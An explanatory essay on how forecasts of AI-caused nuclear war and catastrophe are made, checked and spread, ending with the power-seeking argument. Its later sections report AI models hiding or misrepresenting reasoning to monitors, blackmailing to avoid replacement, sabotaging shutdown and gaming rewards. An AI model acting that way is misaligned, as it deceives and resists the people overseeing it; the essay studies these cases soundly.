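# Forecasts that advanced AI will cause nuclear war or global catastrophe: how they are made and how they can be tested

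## What the forecasts claim and the terms for judging them

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are predictions that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity or take control of the future away from it. They come from computer scientists, heads of AI companies, professional forecasters and anonymous posters on internet forums. Some expect a nuclear war that begins with a machine's error, some expect a disease that someone designs with the help of AI, and others expect AI systems that act against human wishes and can't be stopped. The worry is many years old, but it reached a much wider public in September 2026. That month, as Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI researchers openly acknowledged a chance above zero that AI will kill off humanity within a decade.

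Much of the public argument is about p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios collected several of these estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Elon Musk has said about 20%, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, 10 to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, 10 to 20%. Hinton calls such figures gut feeling. Speakers also define doom differently. Some mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Someone who gives 5% to extinction and someone who gives 40% to loss of control may therefore expect the same future. People also often give a p(doom) without a date.

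### Five claims that "doom" runs together

The mildest claim concerns an accident or attack that kills dozens of people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Such an event might kill nobody, since the damage alone is enough to meet the definition. Some much more alarming headlines also include events that might kill nobody. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, found at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey's definition of "catastrophic" includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms.

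A forecast that AI will contribute to a nuclear war covers the war's cause but not its size, so it does not by itself predict a global catastrophe. One warhead on a remote naval base might kill thousands of people, while an all-out exchange might kill hundreds of millions or more.

Most forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event or process in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Today that means more than 800 million deaths. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people out of fewer than two billion, would not qualify. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at roughly 10% of humanity affected, whether or not those people die, and lists the 1918 pandemic as an example of catastrophic risk.

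Extinction is the death of all humans. Forecasters often use a slightly looser test, a fall of the world population below 5,000. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) took this test from an earlier forecasting tournament. A few thousand survivors might well die out. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a meta-analysis of the smallest population that can sustain itself in the wild, with a median estimate across species of 4,169.

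"Existential catastrophe" is a broader term still, covering extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Rose Hadshar's summary of the tournament's AI forecasts quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". This includes a future in which AI systems control money, weapons and governments while billions of people live on, perhaps in comfort, but have no way to correct the systems. That outcome could not be identified from a death toll, and observers could disagree for decades about whether it had happened. Because it need not involve mass deaths, a person can consistently think an existential catastrophe is more likely than a global catastrophe.

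### Degrees of belief, deadlines and conditions

There is no record of AI-caused catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so a probability in this field is a degree of belief. A forecaster who says 10% considers the event as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Two people can hold different degrees of belief without either making a logical error. A single outcome rarely shows who judged better, since an event with a probability of 10% fails to happen nine times in ten.

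Forecasters can be compared by their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen. Checking this takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that such a record is missing even for forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work, a much less extreme event than global catastrophe.

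A probability also needs a deadline. The chance that something happens by 2100 cannot be smaller than the chance that it happens by 2050, and the difference may be large. In the tournament that Hadshar describes, the median superforecaster put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100.

People who disagree about AI risk this century can give closer forecasts over a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* compared people who worry about AI with sceptics. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by about 20 percentage points. Over the next thousand years, and for a broader set of bad outcomes that included very low well-being, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, concluded that the two groups disagree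 strongly about timing in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He may be right, but the second forecast covers more outcomes as well as a longer period, so we cannot tell from the figures alone how much of the convergence comes from the added time.

Many published figures are conditional forecasts: probabilities given that something else happens first. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. To get an overall probability, a reader has to weight each figure by the chance of its condition. Suppose, for simplicity, that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities and that rapid progress has a 30% chance:

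0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%

A headline that quoted the 10% and dropped the condition would more than double this person's estimate.

### Who counts as an expert or a superforecaster

A domain expert is a person who studies the risk in question, such as an AI researcher or a nuclear weapons scholar. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, "short-range" means up to two years. Nobody has yet shown that superforecasters' skill extends to questions about 2100.

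"Expert" is a looser term. That 2022 tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Two analysts sorted applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, as noticing nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the fraction of participants he met. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common.

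The way a study recruits experts and superforecasters can produce a gap between the two groups before anyone makes a forecast. McCaslin and colleagues found their 21 experts through personal recommendations, and 13 of them put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%. To balance the sample, the researchers then chose three superforecasters to interview because they gave less than 10%. This choice made sense for a study designed to produce good questions, but it means that the difference between the study's experts and its superforecasters doesn't show how expertise affects forecasts.

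### The order that estimates must obey

Some estimates are wrong whatever the future brings, because they contradict each other. For any fixed deadline and any fixed meaning of "caused by AI":

P(extinction from AI) ≤ P(global catastrophe from AI) ≤ P(global catastrophe from any cause)

The right-hand step holds because every global catastrophe from AI is also a global catastrophe. The left-hand step also holds for this century, because humanity could not die out by 2100 without losing at least 10% of its people in some five-year period. If just under 10% died in each of the fifteen five-year periods up to 2100, about a fifth of the present population, some 1.7 billion people, would remain even with no births.

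Forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of volunteers, make a good example. According to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, its users at one point gave 33% to a global catastrophe this century. They gave 40% to AI being the cause if one occurs, and 50% to the loss of at least 95% of humanity if AI causes one. Multiplying along the chain gives:

- global catastrophe from any cause: 33%
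- global catastrophe from AI: 0.33 × 0.40 = 13.2%
- AI kills at least 95% of humanity: 0.132 × 0.50 = 6.6%

Losing 95% of the population would still leave about 400 million people, so the probability of extinction must be below 6.6%. Metaculus put the probability of AI reducing the population below 5,000 at 2%, which is consistent with the other estimates. But the estimates are very uncertain. The middle half of the forecasters ranged from 15% to 75% on AI's share of the risk, and that range alone could move the 13.2% figure anywhere between 5% and 25%.

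The same post records inconsistent prices on Manifold, a prediction market where users bet mostly with play money. Traders put an AI disaster with at least 10,000 deaths before 2029 at 56% and one with at least 1,000 deaths at 55%. Any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so the prices cannot both be right. If each contract paid 100 points when its event happened, a trader could sell the 10,000-death contract for 56, buy the 1,000-death contract for 55, and keep one point whatever happened, plus another 100 if the death toll fell between the two thresholds. Fewer than 15 people had traded there, too few to remove the error.

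Passing this test is a low bar. Someone who gives 99% to all three events is perfectly coherent.

### What "caused by AI" can mean

The ordering holds only if the causal test stays fixed, and forecasting questions use very different tests. Some of the questions in *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* require a malfunction and exclude an AI that follows a human's orders. Others count any disaster in which people used AI as a weapon. Another market question, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, requires AI to be the primary cause and suggests considering who is legally or morally at fault. McCaslin and colleagues use a counterfactual test, which attributes an extinction to AI if it would have been extremely unlikely "but for" AI's substantial involvement within the year before.

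For nuclear war the choice of test can decide the answer. The table applies three tests to four invented cases.

| Case | AI gave the order | AI was primarily at fault | No war without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system with authority to launch misreads its sensors and fires first | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| An AI system reports an attack that is not happening, and a president orders a launch | No | Disputable | Yes |
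| AI locates a rival's missile submarines correctly, and the rival strikes first for fear of losing them | No | No | Yes, if the fear decided the matter |
| Humans start the war, and an automated system fires the retaliation | Yes, for the retaliation | No | No |

The last case shows that AI can give the order in a war that would have happened without it, so "AI gave the order" is not simply a stricter version of "the war would not have happened without AI".

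The counterfactual test captures most of what worries people about AI and nuclear weapons, but it depends on a history that nobody can observe. It could also count every war as caused by AI, because armies that use AI for intelligence, planning and logistics will have it somewhere in the background. Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed on this point. Those who assigned AI a large share of all catastrophic risk argued that it is becoming involved in every route to disaster, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as independent. The word "substantial" and the one-year window are meant to limit the test, but they leave out slower influences, such as an AI arms race that soured relations years earlier.

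A question with a higher death threshold can still get a higher probability if its other terms are broader. Manifold traders gave a 32% chance to an AI disaster before 2030 that causes a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. They gave a lower chance to 100,000 deaths before 2029 from an AI's own malice, recklessness or bad judgement. These estimates don't contradict each other, because the first question also counts misuse, can be met by financial damage alone and has a later deadline.

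### Turning a forum post into a testable question

No date can prove the post "AI will start a nuclear war soon" wrong, because "soon" sets no deadline. Adding a number and a deadline is not always enough to make a forecast testable. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025), a proposed question with a ten-year horizon, has both, but its description is only a link to a news story, so two forecasters could agree on every fact of a future war and still disagree about the answer.

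Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened. McCaslin and colleagues wrote such rules for dozens of vague prompts and checked them for false positives and false negatives. The resulting questions can drift far from their prompts. "Countries incorporating AI decision-making into their nuclear launch process" became a question that resolves as yes if, among other possibilities, an official of a nuclear power says that the country plans to put AI into its weapons control system, even if no missile is launched. Another question requires both that an AI cause more than a million deaths that no human in charge intended and that the world's response be weak, so an AI-caused war followed by effective reform would count as a no.

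A version of the forum post that a forecaster could answer might read:

> Will one state attack another with nuclear weapons before 1 January 2031, with at least one million deaths within twelve months of the first detonation, in a war that would have been extremely unlikely if an AI system had not been substantially involved during the preceding year?

Only an attack counts, so tests and accidents at a state's own bases are excluded. The threshold of a million deaths also excludes a single strike on a remote target. It is still about 800 times lower than the death toll of a global catastrophe, so a high probability of such an attack would be weak evidence about whether humanity will survive. The deadline replaces the word "soon". A poster who meant ten years can object, but should then name another date.

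The question must name in advance who will judge whether AI caused the war. One possibility is a panel of five nuclear weapons scholars, chosen by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute before forecasting opens, who decide by majority within two years of the war. The panel should not rely on official statements alone, because a government that had launched by mistake would have good reason to blame a machine. If launch records stay secret and no majority forms, the question is void, because counting it as a no would reward sceptics when the evidence is simply unavailable.

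A reader who takes the post to mean that a machine will launch the weapons could replace the causal clause with "in which an AI system issued the first launch order without a human decision". A forecaster might then give, to use invented figures, 1% to a nuclear war of this size from any cause, 0.3% to the counterfactual version and 0.02% to the version in which an AI system gives the order. These estimates are consistent with each other, and the original post could mean either of the last two versions. If no such war happens before 2031, a poster who was certain of it was wrong, while the forecaster who said 0.3% has one more resolved question to count towards a record of calibration.

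## How predictions of AI catastrophe form and spread online

The most widely read forecast of AI catastrophe in 2026 began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and explained why on the social network X. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put his own estimate of the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

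A third researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or "similarly bad outcomes", Fortune (2026) reported. The three colleagues publicly agreed with one another but made different claims. Coxon's deadline was a little over three years away, Hubinger's was ten, and Marks included a wider set of outcomes than either. Only Hubinger attached a number, and it applied to his own claim. According to GDN Online, he also called the risk from existing models "low", said he was worried about systems that might soon improve themselves, and did not spell out how humans would die.

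### From one man's estimate to "insider estimates"

Hubinger had written "I personally think", but the local television headline *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (FOX LA) presented his opinion as a property of AI, though it kept his role. The writer Newport went further and accused Anthropic in his title of having threatened to kill billions of people. A month later, *Tudósok kiszámolták, mikor végezhet az emberiséggel az atomháború és a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), in the Hungarian daily Magyar Nemzet, attributed the same figure to "insider estimates", in the plural, without naming Hubinger. It also added a reason that was not in his post, that AI systems have no global off switch.

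Some outlets were more careful. The technology site tbreak told readers that the figure was a personal assessment, that it did not establish an industry consensus, and that its journalists had found no technical forecast from Anthropic with the same probability.

Journalists also made the estimate look better supported by listing it with others. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed Hubinger's figure with those of Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei, although Amodei had spoken only of things going "really, really badly", which most people could survive. Readers who see these figures together will probably assume they all estimate the same thing.

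The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of news about harms and hazards from AI, and the database includes the resignation. The entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), has an AI-written summary and a notice that the text does not represent the OECD's official views. Anyone who counts these entries to see whether AI is becoming more dangerous will therefore be counting Coxon's opinion as if it were an event.

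### Why this warning travelled and earlier ones did not

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared it with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which made a very similar complaint about safety, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about one million views in 48 hours. According to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), the subject hardly registered in the White House or Congress at that time. In September, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post.

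Some reports also turned the view count into a count of people or accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Lichtenberg at one point wrote of 100 million accounts. X counts how often it displays a post, so one person who scrolls past it twice can add two views. The posts therefore reached fewer people than the view count, and it is unknown how many of them agreed.

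Lichtenberg attributes the spread of Coxon's post mainly to timing. Americans had turned against data centres early in 2026, and by September 71% or more opposed having one nearby, so they were receptive to a warning about the companies behind them. That is plausible, but Coxon's post also differed from the others because a senior colleague still at the company confirmed it with a number. We can't tell from one viral post which of these mattered more.

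His other explanation is the cascade. In what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and they repeat it, so others hear it more often too. An information cascade can happen even among people who reason well. Suppose each person in a queue has a private clue about whether a danger is real, and each clue is right two times in three. Before seeing any clue, everyone considers the two possibilities equally likely. They announce their verdicts in turn. If the first two both say "real", the third should agree even when her own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. The same is true for everyone after her. A thousand people may therefore agree on the strength of two clues, which justify a probability of 80%. If the danger is not real, the first two clues will both be wrong one time in nine.

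Hubinger and Marks work on AI safety at a leading company and have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, so their agreement with Coxon is partly independent evidence for the warning. It is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be, because the three shared an employer, many of the same data and probably many conversations. The senators and the millions who reposted the warning added almost nothing to the evidence.

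Many commentators doubted the motive instead. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and Axios found that people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or a deliberate use of fear as marketing. The marketing theory fits Coxon badly. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had quit two months before any of his equity in the company would have vested. His willingness to give up a large sum is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. A critical column in Fortune (2026) credited him for the sacrifice but noted that he had aimed his main appeal at other AI researchers, which left the wider public with little to act on.

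### The November report on laboratory staff

A second wave began on 24 November, this time from anonymous testimony. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. According to the sources, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or given a misleading account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

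An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that a model can be dangerous even if only company staff use it. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might delay or withhold its work even if doing so hurt the company.

Other outlets retold the Axios story the same day. Axios's own headline described models "too powerful to ever release", although some of the sources expected a fix. The headline of Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) added the words "horror" and "secretly terrified". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* took its headline from one side of the disagreement but reported both sides in the article. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* collected reactions from politicians and commentators. Senator Brian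 Schatz called the alarm nearly universal, and an AI commentator said that "the cognitive nuclear bomb is nigh".

All of these articles and posts go back to one set of interviews. Mills's sources included people outside the two companies, so "more than two dozen" is not the number of worried employees, and "many" does not specify a number. Some of her sources may also have been among those who spoke publicly in September. The report contained no probability of extinction. Its description of what models did in tests is the most useful part, because other researchers can look for the same behaviour. That behaviour is evidence about whether people can keep control of advanced AI, but only indirect evidence about the probability of extinction.

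### Whether talk of doom crowds out other dangers

One common criticism is that warnings of AI catastrophe, whether or not they are true, take attention away from other problems. In *The problem with P(doom)*, a column first published in the Financial Times, Harford (2026) argued that people often make predictions to get attention, and that the AI industry now gets so much attention that nuclear war, pandemics and financial collapse get too little. He doubted that exchanging estimates helps even with AI. He argued that regulation, jobs, misinformation and the prevention of extinction all need serious discussion, and suspected that the ritual exchange of numbers is a way to avoid that discussion.

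Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this criticism in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all, they showed different groups news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

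This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed stock of worry about AI, but it doesn't settle Harford's complaint. The experiments recorded what people said soon after reading a few headlines, while Harford is concerned with what newspapers cover and what politicians spend their time on, including dangers unrelated to AI. Front-page space and legislative time are limited, so topics compete for them. Coverage of a large medical study in October is an example of how that can happen.

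### The Lancet Commission and its headlines

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 experts and leaders, assessed 17 threats up to 2100. It measured most of them in disability-adjusted life years, or years of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Dockrill (2026) reported in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that obesity had the largest avoidable burden, at 23.1 billion of these years. The Commission put two threats in a separate category for their "extinction potential": malicious AI, and nuclear war followed by famine. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because an impact or eruption this century is so unlikely.

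The headlines were mostly about nuclear war and AI. Euronews' *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (2026) is typical. Magyar Nemzet's headline wrongly announced that scientists had calculated when nuclear war and AI might finish off humanity. The year 2100 was simply the last year of their model. The Lancet's editors wrote in an accompanying editorial, quoted by Common Dreams, that the likelihood of both dangers "remains low". Ibrahim Abubakar, a member of the Commission, explains in UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* that the aim was not to scare anyone.

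The label "malicious AI" is also misleading, because a reader of the headlines would think only of criminals and hostile states. Common Dreams quotes a passage in which the Commission's members count loss of control among the dangers, with AI systems that start seeking to disempower or eliminate humans.

The Commission estimated that malicious AI puts about 10.4 billion years of healthy life at stake, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. Divided among the 8.2 billion people now alive, that is roughly 15 months each. If everyone died, each person would lose decades, so the figure must either describe a much smaller disaster or be greatly reduced to account for low probability. CNN also reported that the forecasters who worked with the Commission disagreed widely about AI, and that the AI estimates are theoretical because no malicious AI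 event has happened on a global scale. The obesity figure is given in the same unit but rests on far more data.

The probabilities reported from the Commission's work for AI by 2100 are 2.1% and 12% for a global catastrophe, and 0.4% and 3% for extinction. Rounded to the same precision, the medians that superforecasters and domain experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament are the same four numbers, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the Commission took them from the tournament, they are opinions given before ChatGPT was released, and their appearance in a leading medical journal in 2026 neither updates nor confirms them. Citing the tournament and the Commission as two sources would then count one source twice.

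### Ten per cent from 241 language models

Chatbots have become another source of such numbers. News sites ask them for the odds of a world war and print the reply. Kauk (2026), a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked them about AI far more carefully in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, using a question taken word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The question, which sets no deadline, is how likely future advances in AI are to wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely.

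On 6 November 2026, Kauk sent the question to general-purpose language models through a service that offers access to many developers' systems. He used every setting for how long a model reasons before it answers, and repeated each query five times. Each reply had to contain a probability, a 90% interval around it, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a short explanation. The final sample had 241 models from 33 developers, and Kauk compared their answers at default settings with the researchers' answers.

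| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

A small part of the contrast comes from the method, because Kauk averaged five replies per model while each researcher answered once. His reliability figures imply that single replies would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. Only about 54% of the variation among single replies reflected stable differences between models and settings. The rest was chance variation from one run to the next, so journalists who ask a chatbot once may get an answer that isn't typical of it.

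Newer models agreed more closely with one another but did not give higher estimates. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among later ones. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates: a typical model gave 7.0% at the lowest prices and 13.2% at the highest. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimate, though at the maximum setting it raised the upper end of the interval by 2.7 points. Loss of control over AI was the chosen cause in 88% of answers, and almost none chose malicious use, the danger named in the Lancet Commission's label.

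Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, so they shouldn't be counted as 241 separate votes for 10%. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes published surveys on this question, and then shape the answers by similar methods. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and more may have relied on them without mentioning them. The models' median also lies between the researchers' median and their mean, which is consistent with his conclusion.

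A standard formula gives a sense of how much shared errors matter. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average of n answers is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nobody knows ρ, the correlation between the models' errors. If it were 0.1, the 241 models would be equivalent to about ten independent opinions, and if it were 0.5, to about two. Adding another thousand models would hardly help in either case. Close agreement among the models also doesn't rule out a shared error, because they would agree just as closely if they all gave the same wrong answer.

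Kauk leaves open the possibility that language models' estimates might come to rest partly on knowledge of their own capabilities, if their existing ability to predict what they can and can't do improves. The higher figures from expensive models are consistent with this, but ordinary differences in training could also explain them, and price is only a rough guide to capability. Kauk suggests training models without any published estimates to see whether they still arrive at about 10%. Until someone does that, it is safest to treat his result as a record of what a chatbot will probably tell someone who asks. Even this may change with the wording, because he used a single English prompt.

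### Selection, anchoring and repeated counting

The forecasts people see online are a poor sample of the opinions people hold. A researcher who thinks the danger is 0.1% has little reason to resign over it, and a post saying so would be unlikely to draw 100 million views. Sharing also varies with wording. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), William Brady and colleagues examined 563,312 posts and found that each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more sharing. Coxon's charge that the companies are "gambling with our lives" is language of this kind, though the posts in the study were about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, so the size of the effect may differ for AI.

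Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have already seen. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes the classic experiment, in which people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median guess was 25 after the low number and 45 after the high one, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with Africa. A probability from a Nobel laureate is a much more persuasive starting point, and 10% now often appears as an estimate of AI risk. It's reasonable to suspect that anchoring affects the public's estimates too, but the wheel experiment doesn't measure how strong the effect is there. Neither does Kauk's poll, which can't distinguish a model that repeats a survey result from one that adjusts its estimate towards it.

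Repeated counting is easier to check, because anyone can trace a figure to its origin. The "insider estimates" come from Hubinger, and the November headlines come from Mills's interviews. The models' 10% comes at least partly from human writing. Articles about Kauk's poll may also enter the training data of later models, which could then repeat the figure. These examples show that repeated counting happens, but they don't measure what share of public belief depends on it.

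None of this is a reason to think the warnings are false. Lichtenberg points out that Kuran and Sunstein's cascade amplifies a true claim as readily as a false one. We would also expect someone who had found a real danger to sound frightened. Popularity isn't evidence that a warning is true either, since Hubinger's estimate would be just as good or bad if only ten people had read it. To judge it, a reader needs Hubinger's reasons for believing that superintelligence may come soon, that people may fail to control it, and that the failure could kill everyone.

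## The argument from advanced AI to loss of human control

The usual argument that people will lose control of advanced AI does not assume that the AI hates anyone. It has six steps:

1. People build highly capable AI systems that make plans and pursue goals.
2. Some of these systems have goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that has more resources and stays switched on, so the systems seek power.
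4. They gain a large amount of it.
5. People cannot take it back.
6. Many people die, or everyone does.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith worked out the best-known version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such dangers. He thinks a permanent and unwanted loss of human power would very probably be an existential catastrophe in itself, so his version has no step about deaths.

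### From capable systems to unintended goals

Carlsmith is concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. The main reason to expect companies to build them is that planning and an understanding of the world help with most valuable work. But companies may not need such systems, because a collection of narrow tools might do the same work without any of them planning beyond its own small task. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2021, because developers now compete to sell AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

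Unintended goals can arise because developers reward a system in training for something they can measure, which may differ from what they want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated gardener for having few dry tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. Researchers trained another program to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue the keys themselves. In a level with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

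Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that both cases involve very simple systems. He adds that a goal can be slightly wrong without being dangerous. For example, an AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to seize power. Language models also interpret instructions far better than a program that deals only with keys and chests. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

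However, an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model will do. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), published by Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 models in charge of email at a fictional company. The models read that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical but went ahead anyway. The situation was artificial, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals. Anthropic knew of no such case among real users at the time.

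### Why many goals make power useful

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the third step instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same things useful for achieving them. For example, a system that manages a warehouse and one that proves theorems both need to stay switched on to do their work.

Alexander Turner and colleagues put the idea into mathematical form in 2021. In a much simplified version, an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, the chance that it will prefer to stay on is three in four. If staying on gives it 99 outcomes to choose from, the chance rises to 99 in 100. But this calculation treats all goals as equally likely, whereas developers do not pick goals at random and can train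 a system specifically to accept shutdown.

Thorstad's main objection is that the argument infers a strong claim from a much weaker one. Power would help many agents reach their goals, but they wouldn't necessarily pursue it, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad could use more money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it. An agent that pursues power might also stop far short of taking it from all of humanity. The argument requires agents that would go that far to reach their goals, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorem shows that such agents are likely.

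This is a serious gap. But Thorstad asks for evidence about a wide range of intelligent agents, and a few might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If companies deploy a thousand kinds of agent and one seeks power without limit, the outcome depends on whether people, or the other 999 kinds, can stop it.

Experiments on shutdown support a modest version of the third step. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. The resistance was probably a means of finishing the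 task, with no separate drive to survive. That fits Bostrom's argument quite well, since he never assumed a survival instinct, but a model that stops resisting when given a clearer instruction is very different from one that would disempower humanity.

### Gaining power and keeping it

A capable AI system with unwanted goals might resist people's attempts to stop the harm it causes. Carlsmith contrasts this with a leak from a nuclear plant, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. The system could earn or steal money, pay people to work for it, copy itself to other computers and influence politics. It could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful services. It might also behave well for a long time after its release because seeking power openly was not yet worth the risk.

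The best reason to doubt that such a system would keep its power is that people learn from accidents. Early failures would probably be small and could lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps treaties. Carlsmith gives the example of nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back after well-known accidents.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years, was much less hopeful in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He wrote that the coronavirus pandemic did about $10 trillion of damage, and that he did not expect governments to ban even gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He also expected few warnings, because an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage can probably do far more. Carlsmith had some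 sympathy with that point, but thought an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would provoke research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that it might, but doubted that any AI would be dangerous enough to kill that many people and still weak enough to stop.

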